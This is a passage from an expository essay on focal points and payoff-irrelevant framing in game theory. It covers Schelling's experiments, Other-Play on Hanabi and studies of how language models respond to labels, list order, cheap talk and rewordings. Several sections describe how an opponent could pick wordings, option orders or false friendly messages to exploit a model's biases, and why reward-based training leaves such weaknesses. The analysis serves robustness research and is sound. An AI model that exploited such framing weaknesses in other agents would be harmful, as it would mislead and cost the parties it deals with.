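Training rewards agents for using such features. Suppose the agent chooses the red box with probability m and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining nine, while its partner does the same with probability n. They match with probability mn + (1 − m)(1 − n)/9. Increasing m changes this probability at the rate (10n − 1)/9, which is positive whenever the partner chooses red more than one time in ten. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so if both start above one in ten, they choose red more and more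 often until they always choose it.

If the agent instead pays the other player 1 coin whenever they match, the formula's sign reverses, so training pushes the agent away from red whenever the other player favours it. The only safe policy is to choose all ten boxes equally often. The boxes and the colour are the same in both games, and only the other player's interests have changed.

### Focal points

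In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called an option like the red box a focal point. He asked people when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, although any other time and place would have worked as well if both had chosen it. Experiments such as those in *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) support his idea. When every match pays the same, people use the labels to match more often than they would by choosing at random.

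Focal points can help players coordinate even when they disagree about which match is best. In another of Schelling's small experiments, two players each chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, the first won $3 and the second $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither won anything. In the first role, 16 of 22 people chose heads, and in the second, 15 of 22 did, although a match on tails would have paid the second group more.

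If the players ignore the labels, each chooses their favoured option 60% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They match in 48% of games and win $1.20 each on average. Pairing Schelling's subjects at random would have given the first group about $1.66 and the second about $1.25, so even the second group, which the convention put at a disadvantage, would have done slightly better than by ignoring the labels. Schelling concluded that players who need a signal to coordinate have to accept whichever one is available, even if it favours the other side.

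Later experiments found that conflict weakens focal points. Crawford and colleagues reported in 2008 that payoff differences of only 2% could make people match less often than if they had chosen at random. They suggested that people use labels only to break ties between otherwise equally good options. That seems too strong. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separated unequal payoffs from conflict over which outcome the players prefer, two things that usually occur together. People still used labels to coordinate when payoffs were unequal, so the drop in matching probably comes from the conflict over outcomes.

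### Signals that raise everyone's payoff

Schelling's two players could do better still by watching a coin toss. If they both choose whatever the coin shows, they always match, and each wins $2.50 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it, since they win nothing when their choices differ. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, and the traffic light in the earlier example works the same way. The coin doesn't affect the payoffs, but players who ignore it give up more than half of what they could earn.

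Aumann's concept also covers signals that the players receive privately, which can be better than any public signal. In one version of Chicken, two drivers get 6 points each if both yield and 0 each if neither does. If only one yields, he gets 2 and the other gets 7. A mediator draws one of three plans with equal probability: both yield, only the first yields, or only the second yields. He tells each driver only that driver's part.

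If the mediator tells a driver to yield, he knows the other is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding earns him (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going earns 7/2 = 3.5, so he obeys. If the mediator tells him to go, he knows the other will yield, so he obeys again. Each driver averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 points, compared with 4.5 if a public coin decides who yields and about 4.67 if both randomise without a signal.

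An agent that had learned from adversaries to disregard such advice would lose points here for itself and its partner.

### Partners who have never met

Labels help only if the partner responds to them in the same way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 point, but which of the nine they settle on is arbitrary. When agents from different pairs play together, they match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

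The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from the rest in its payoff, so strangers can find it without any shared convention. Other-Play is a training method that makes agents find it. The designer supplies a list of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and in every training game each agent sees the game through its own random relabelling. A habit such as "pull lever 4" then stops earning anything, because lever 4 for one agent is some other lever for its partner. Formally, the agent's policy π₁ and its partner's policy π₂ maximise

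E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the average score and E is the average over all the relabellings φ. Hu and colleagues call the differences between relabellings "payoff irrelevant", in the same sense as here. They prove that if every designer uses Other-Play, none can do better by switching to another method, and that no other such arrangement gives a higher score, as long as the agents share no labels.

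Hu and colleagues also tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about what they hold. The rules treat the card colours alike, so the researchers shuffled them. The table shows average scores out of 25. "Card prediction" is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is worth playing.

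| Training method | With its own training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column alone does not show the problem. One ordinary self-play agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Card prediction helped as much as Other-Play, presumably because it made agents act on the literal meaning of the hints.

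Twenty members of a board-game club then played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by all three methods and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. But some private codes survived Other-Play. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that shuffling the colours can't prevent.

Other-Play therefore produces frame-invariance through cooperation, but the invariance comes from the designer's shuffling rather than from exploitation by another player. This is a drawback in the game with ten equally good boxes. Two people would both choose the red one, but an Other-Play agent earns 0.1 because the payoffs don't set any box apart.

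Other-Play also doesn't always solve the problem it was meant for, which is getting separately trained agents to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score. Suppose two of the ten levers are worth 0.9, but one of them also gives 0.1 if only one player pulls it. That difference means no relabelling swaps the two levers, so a policy of always pulling one of them scores 0.9, whichever lever it is. Separately trained agents may therefore pick different levers. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal, but they note that the approach was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

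### What stands out to a language model

Language models already share many labels because they learn from much the same text. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions asked only for a choice, and others asked the models to match a partner's choice. The researchers measured how likely two randomly chosen respondents were to give the same answer.

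When the instructions asked only for a choice, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Aharon and colleagues think people used cultural associations on the Nottingham questions, while the models tended to choose options that were central in the list or structure. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

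Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often chose the first option in a list whose order was random. This is what we would expect if the model looks for a difference in payoff, finds none, and falls back on how the options are presented. List order is a poor guide when the partner may see a different order. Shuffling also hurt the models in the coordination tests by Cobben and colleagues.

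Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with some conflict, in which a person and a model each assign disks on a board to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, its owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. GPT-oss-120B played most like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player, although distance doesn't affect a disk's value. With plain instructions, a smaller version of the model earned 28.5 points on average, and the person earned 18.8. When told to be greedy, the smaller model earned 25.3 and the person 15.0, so both did worse when the model ignored the obvious division.

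When partners must do different things to coordinate, a shared sense of what stands out hurts them. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had 13 models play single rounds against copies of themselves, and told each model this. They rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the same result as the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike.

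Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. But in games that reward choosing different actions, several of the open models scored below −0.5, because both copies reasoned to the same choice. Sinishaw and colleagues note that the copies had nothing to break the tie. Calling one of them "the driver on the left" would have broken it, if both knew a rule for who goes first. The label would not change the payoffs, but a model that ignored it would keep colliding with its copy.

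### Whether stability paid

In the cheap-talk experiment by Lorè and colleagues, one-sentence messages made four small models switch actions much less often in repeated games. Fewer switches don't by themselves mean that the models did better, since two players who defect in every round never switch. Lorè and colleagues therefore also compared the payoffs. Every game used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different arrangements. Two of the games, Snowdrift and Harmony, rank the outcomes like Chicken and the Prisoner's Delight, respectively. The table gives average points per player per round.

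| Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Chicken | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Prisoner's Delight | 3.40 | 4.43 |

Greater stability did come with better payoffs, mainly because mutual cooperation was the behavior that became stable. In the Stag Hunt, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 56% to 83%.

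The gain was very uneven. Qwen's average in the Stag Hunt rose from 2.61 to 4.57 and Granite's from 2.40 to 4.22, while Falcon's went from 4.12 to 4.14 and Gemma's from 4.40 to 4.55. Qwen and Granite were the two models that alternated almost mechanically without messages. Two copies that alternate in step earn 5 one round and 1 the next, an average of 3, when they could earn 5 every round. Much of the benefit therefore came from reducing this alternation, which Falcon and Gemma did much less to begin with.

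Only part of the stability came from what the messages said. Lorè and colleagues replayed the games up to each decision, changed the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points when the prompt presented them as extra text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt attributed them to the partner. Qwen therefore responded to the content, its apparent source and the mere presence of text.

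### Hunting stag with friends and strangers

In the Stag Hunt with these payoffs, a player who hunts stag gets 5 if the partner does too and 0 otherwise. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 if not. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If the agent thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p, stag earns 5p on average and hare earns 1 + 2p, so stag is better when p is above one third.

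A frame can determine which side of that line the agent is on. Suppose a neutral description leads each of two players to expect the other to hunt stag with probability 0.25. The expected payoff is then 1.5 for hare and 1.25 for stag, so both hunt hare and get 1 point each. If a story about two friends raises both estimates to 0.6, the expected payoff is 3 for stag and 2.2 for hare, so both hunt stag and get 5 each. The higher estimates turn out to be right because both players responded to the story. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 moved in this direction in the tests by Lorè and Heydari.

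The same responsiveness loses points if the partner doesn't share it. An agent that hunts stag because of the friendly story gets 0 if its partner hunts hare, instead of the 1 it would have got by hunting hare. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner has a greater temptation to exploit the agent, since persuading it to cooperate and then defecting earns the partner 5 instead of 3.

Even in the Stag Hunt, a partner would send a message such as "let's both hunt stag" whatever he planned, because a partner who intends to hunt hare gets 3 if the agent hunts stag and only 1 if it doesn't. The agent therefore can't infer his plan from the message. The message can still work by making one of the two equilibria stand out, as the red box does.

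Whether training favours heeding the frame therefore depends on the mix of partners. Suppose a share x of them follow the friendly frame and hunt stag, while the others hunt hare whatever they write, and the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that heeds the frame earns 5x on average, and one that always hunts hare earns 3x + (1 − x). Training then favours heeding the frame when more than a third of partners hunt stag, and ignoring it otherwise.

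### Telling allies from rivals

An agent that could tell friendly partners from others would do better than one that always ignores the frame or always heeds it. With 20% friendly partners, always ignoring the frame earns an average of 1.4 points a round, and always heeding it earns 1. An agent that identified every partner correctly would earn 1.8. With a cue that is right 80% of the time about both kinds of partner, an agent that heeded the frame only when the cue indicated a friendly partner would earn 1.56. The cue has to be right more than two thirds of the time for this to beat always ignoring the frame.

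An agent can sometimes tell from the payoffs how to treat a label. In the game with ten boxes, it needs to know only that it and its partner win together, and then it can follow any hint they can both see, while in matching pennies it needs to know only that the other player wins when it loses. An agent that checks the payoffs before reacting to the wording can respond to the same words differently in the two games. When interests partly coincide, as with Crawford and Sobel's adviser, it should believe only some messages, and those only up to a point. Training can teach this only if it includes games of each kind, because an agent that has met only rivals has no reason to learn when labels help.

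A friendly message can't be the cue if players lose nothing by sending it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated players who may send a cooperative signal and then decide whether to help each other. Some players, here called helpers, signal and help only those who also signal, while impostors signal but never help. Suppose a player who helps loses 1 point and the other player gains 5. Two helpers get 4 each. An impostor gets 5 from a helper, who loses 1, and two impostors get 0. Against either type, an impostor scores 1 point more than a helper would, so impostors spread until the signal no longer predicts help.

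In the simulations by Song and colleagues, cooperation failed completely when any player could meet any other, and rose only slightly if players occasionally tried strategies at random. It survived when each player dealt only with a few neighbours, because helpers formed clusters and mostly met each other. These clusters protected them in a way that the signal couldn't.

A partner's past behaviour is harder to fake, and language models seem to take it into account. In another replay, Lorè and colleagues combined a cooperative or selfish message with a cooperative or selfish last move by the partner. After a cooperative move, Gemma was 11.9 percentage points more likely to switch actions if the message was selfish than if it was cooperative. After a selfish move, it was 24.3 points less likely to switch if the message was selfish. The last move affected, to some degree, how all four models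 responded to messages. But the experiment measured switching, so it doesn't show that models stop believing a partner who lies.

*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied groups with some unreliable members. Copies of a language model played a Stag Hunt that needed a minimum number of stag hunters, and each saw a public record of the others' moves. The software secretly reversed some players' choices, both in the record and in the outcome. With five players and three stag hunters needed, the group succeeded in 97% of rounds when the software reversed one player's choices and 12% when it reversed four players'.

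Players whose choices the software left unchanged hunted stag less often when more of the other players were unreliable, roughly in line with the record. But a rule that counted every report equally predicted their choices about as well as one that weighted each player's reports by past reliability, so there is no sign that the models worked out whom to trust. They had little chance to, since games lasted at most four rounds. Following the record was also sensible, because the software reversed the actions as well as the reports, so the record accurately showed what each player had done.

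The agent also needs information about who wrote the words and who else can see them. A hint in its own prompt can't help it coordinate with a partner whose prompt doesn't contain the hint. In a long conversation, the description of a game may come from the designer, a partner or a rival quoting either of them. Qwen's opposite reactions to "The sky is blue" show that a model can react to the source named in its prompt, but the safety of an agent that relied on that name would depend on the software that filled it in.

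## Frames that nobody chose

Much of the wording in a language model's prompts has no strategic purpose. A programmer calls two actions A and B out of habit, the software lists one first, and whoever writes the prompt picks a business story because it came to mind. The model may still play worse under some of these wordings than under others, but nobody is looking for the ones that make it play worst.

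Many accidental changes of wording probably do little harm. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 to a common fund in the original game and 18.8 when the game was retold as a community project, though the retold version ran only once. But in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues found that the dollar values six models put on flights, apartments and hotel rooms depended on whether the prompt asked for a maximum price or for a comparison of two offers.

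### Average loss and worst loss

When frames come up by chance, training raises the agent's average reward over all of them. This can favour an agent with a serious weakness in some frames over one that is safe in every frame.

Suppose matching pennies comes with 100 equally likely cover stories, and the opponent sees the story but can't choose it. One agent shows heads 50% of the time under 99 of the stories and 80% of the time under the other. A second agent shows heads 51% of the time under all 100.

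| Agent | Average loss per round | Loss under the worst story |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 under 99 stories, 80% heads under one | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 51% heads under every story | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first agent earns more in training, but an opponent who could later choose the story would take 30 times as much from it as from the second agent.

Training will eventually correct the first agent, but slowly. By the gradient formula for matching pennies, a frame seen in 1% of games gets about a hundredth of the training signal of one seen in every game. With the learning rate of 0.02 used earlier and an opponent who keeps showing heads, moving from 80% heads to 50% takes about 160 rounds if the story comes up every time, and about 16,000 if it comes up once in 100 rounds. A story that comes up once in 100,000 rounds has a 90% chance of not appearing in a run of 10,000.

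Training gives no direct feedback on a frame that never appears, so the agent's play under it can change only through parameters shared with other frames. Suppose the agent's θ is the sum of a part shared by all frames and a part specific to each frame, and the agent starts at 80% heads under every frame. If training uses a single frame, it changes both parts equally, as in the earlier example. When the agent reaches 50/50 under that frame, its chance of heads under a new one has fallen only to 67%.

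With 40 frames in training, each frame's own part changes only when that frame comes up, while the shared part changes every time. The shared part therefore accounts for about 98% of the correction, and the agent's chance of heads under a new frame falls to 51%. An opponent who found a new frame would win 0.02 coins a round instead of 0.33.

As before, this works only for a mistake the frames share. If the agent had leaned towards heads under half of the frames and equally strongly towards tails under the other half, the pushes on the shared part would have cancelled. Training would then have corrected each lean through that frame's own part, leaving the agent's play under new frames unchanged.

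Varied wordings are easy to produce. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 40 rewordings of each game, most of them written with ChatGPT. They change the story and small formatting details but keep the actions and payoffs. Even 40 rewordings can miss a rare weakness. If one wording in a hundred is harmful, a random set of 40 has a 67% chance of containing none.

### When the wording goes with the payoffs

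So far the frame has had nothing to do with which action is best. In real text the two are often correlated, since stories about rival firms tend to describe situations where cooperating hurts the cooperator, and stories about teams tend to describe situations where it helps.

Suppose an agent trains on two kinds of game, one that rewards defection, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one that rewards cooperation, like the Prisoner's Delight. Half of the games come with a business story, and 95% of those reward defection. The other half come with a teamwork story, and 95% of those reward cooperation. The prompt always states the payoffs. The table shows how often each policy picks the rewarded action.

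| Policy | Pairing as in training | Stories assigned at random | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the wording | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Reads the payoffs without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reads the payoffs with 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always defects | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If business stories in training accompany games that reward defection, and teamwork stories accompany games that reward cooperation, an agent that defects in the first and cooperates in the second looks competent throughout training. It fails when the pairing changes. An opponent who writes the stories has an incentive to change the pairing by describing games that reward defection as teamwork.

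Ordinary reward does little to remove the habit because reading the payoffs and reading the wording lead to the same choice in 95% of games. If a correct choice earns 1 point, reading the payoffs perfectly earns an average of only 0.05 points more per game than following the wording, so it isn't worthwhile if the extra computation loses more than that.

The habit is also hard to train away. Many methods for training language models sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *GIFT*, for example, uses groups of 16. Suppose a model already follows the story 99% of the time. In a game where the story is misleading, there is an 85% chance that all 16 answers are wrong. They all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the failure, as in the stalled self-play runs.

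Only about 0.7% of all games contain both a wrong answer that followed the story and a right one that didn't. Games in which the story was right and one answer didn't follow it are 19 times as common, and they train the model to follow the story more closely.

Following the wording can be reasonable when the prompt doesn't state the payoffs, as in Robinson and Burden's stories, because the setting may be the best evidence the agent has about them. In those stories, an agent that guesses from the setting is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% without it.

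Even when the prompt states the payoffs, an agent that often misreads them should take the wording into account. One agent in the table reads the payoffs correctly 90% of the time. If it reads the payoffs in a business story as rewarding cooperation, either the game is one of the 5% of exceptions that reward cooperation and it read the payoffs correctly (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045), or the game is an ordinary one and it misread them (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095). The second is about twice as likely, so the agent should defect. It should trust its own reading over the story only if it reads payoffs correctly more than 95% of the time.

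This reasoning holds only while particular stories stay paired with particular payoffs. A designer can prevent that pairing by assigning stories to payoff tables at random. The wording then no longer predicts the payoffs, and an agent gains by reading the payoffs even if it often misreads them.

### Sound preferences, unsound labels

Ordinary training seems to leave behind a particular kind of mistake. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. The models had no added training on games and faced no opponents. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return varies) of two portfolios, and the model answered with one letter.

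The models were consistent on the economic content. All 12 preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Eleven models did so in at least 95% of these cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%, so there would be few cycles for the classic money pump to exploit.

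The models were much less consistent about labels and position. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models strongly favoured one letter, scoring below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means an even split. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others also changed the relative odds of choosing the original two, drastically in some models.

Buchanan and Foster got these good results after showing each pair in both orders and averaging out the effect of position. This is a reasonable way to measure a preference, but a trader who controls the order of the options would face the model without that correction.

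They also tested the seven open models without averaging out position. They showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, which meant it had switched portfolios.

| Pair of portfolios | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other lower risk | 14% |
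| Equally good, by the model's estimated preferences | 42% |

Position therefore decided the choice mainly when little was at stake. For Qwen3-14B, Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that being listed first had about the same effect on the choice as 2 extra percentage points of expected return, which a clearly better portfolio easily outweighs. This also makes the bias hard to train away with reward, because choosing by position loses nothing when two portfolios are equally good and very little when they are nearly equal. A trader could still exploit the bias many times and collect that small amount each time.

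Rewording the prompt sometimes changed the preferences themselves. With the original wording, the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B imply that it would choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 20% over an 18% return with a standard deviation of 40%. When a more compact prompt presented the same menus, the model's estimated risk aversion almost vanished, which would reverse that choice. The estimates for Gemma 4, a larger model, hardly changed.

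Asking four of the smaller models to explain their thinking before answering didn't remove the position bias, which grew in three of them and reversed in the fourth.

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama-3.1-8B to have a chosen attitude to risk by adjusting it directly towards target probabilities, with no reward and no opponent. An earlier version of this training taught only the attitude to risk and allowed for the model's existing position bias. With a nearly risk-neutral target, the model's score on identical portfolios worsened from 0.84 to 0.61.

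The later version added penalties for treating identical portfolios differently, for failing to switch letters when the portfolios switched places, and for reacting to a useless third option. The score rose to 0.99, but this run also used more data and a different scale for the targets, so the penalties may not account for the whole increase. For a more risk-averse target, the earlier version had already removed almost all of the bias on identical portfolios.

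Training without competition can therefore make a model nearly insensitive to labels and order. But the designer had to name the irrelevant features in advance, and the penalties covered only those.

### What varied training covers

Nie and colleagues varied the payoffs at random instead. Training used only games with two or three actions per player, but some of the skill carried over to games with seven, in addition to the gains on five-action games described earlier. The untrained model solved none of the seven-action games. Training on correct answers raised success to 32%, and training on the exploitability reward raised it to 18%.

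The trained models also handled some irrelevant material well. When Nie and colleagues padded the prompt for a three-action game with unrelated notes until it was as long as one for a twelve-action game, the models still succeeded 83% of the time. They then enlarged three-action games to twelve actions by adding ones that no sensible player would choose. Models trained on correct answers solved 95% of these games, but only 6% when the extra payoffs were random, which makes a different and harder game. Buchanan and Foster's untrained models, by contrast, often changed their odds when a single useless option was added.

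A change in the training games then showed that the number of actions had not varied enough. Training on correct answers for games with three to five actions, instead of two or three, nearly doubled success on seven-action games, to 62%. But in games with twelve actions, the share of valid answers fell from 99% to 0%, because the model could no longer write a list of twelve probabilities that the software could read.

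The model was failing to produce the required format, not responding to the wording, and the failure came from training on worked solutions rather than from reinforcement learning. Still, a test that stopped at seven actions would have shown only an improvement. In a related experiment, teaching the model to write out its working brought valid answers back to 93%, but success at twelve actions stayed at 4%, so the format was not the only obstacle.

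*GIFT* varies the wording as well as the numbers. It trains small Qwen models on mathematics, noughts and crosses, a word-guessing game about a hidden spy, and nine simple games presented as payoff tables. Each of the three kinds of game has several prompt templates, which according to *GIFT* make the models more robust to changes of prompt. But *GIFT* doesn't test this by comparing training on one template with training on several, or by trying the models on wordings left out of training. The opponents are fixed models, so they don't search for harmful wordings.

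Training on the payoff tables alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success on such games from 40% to 64%. The model may have learned to read payoffs better, memorized nine games, or both.

*GIFT* also multiplies some of the payoff tables by −1. This changes the equilibria, although the paper's justification is that they stay the same. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. After the change of sign, defecting earns −5 and −1, and cooperating earns −3 and 0, so cooperating is better against both.

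*GIFT* doesn't report whether the software worked out the equilibrium from the changed table or kept the original answer. If it used the changed table, the error was useful, because the model could no longer succeed in that game by always choosing the second action. If it kept the original answer, it rewarded the wrong action whenever the sign changed.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested a model under a new presentation after reinforcement learning on a board game. The training made models more robust to small changes in the text. But when the prompt drew the board with keyboard characters instead of describing it in sentences, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. The position on the board was the same, so the change was payoff-irrelevant. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of reading such a drawing, which an untrained model would share, but the training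 evidently hadn't taught the model to recognise the same board in both forms.

Random wordings cover more frames than an opponent would pick, but an opponent is better at finding the worst one. Suppose only one of 1,000 wordings makes the agent show heads 80% of the time. In 10,000 rounds with random wordings, each comes up about 10 times, and the agent needs about 160 rounds with the harmful one to correct its play. An opponent who tries wordings and keeps the one that wins could find it in the first thousand rounds and use it in every round after that, which gives the agent more than enough practice. But he has no reason to return to the other 999 wordings, so the agent gets no practice with them in other games, where some may be harmful. A designer who wants both broad coverage and practice against the worst wording can let the opponent choose the wording in some games and choose it at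 random in the rest.
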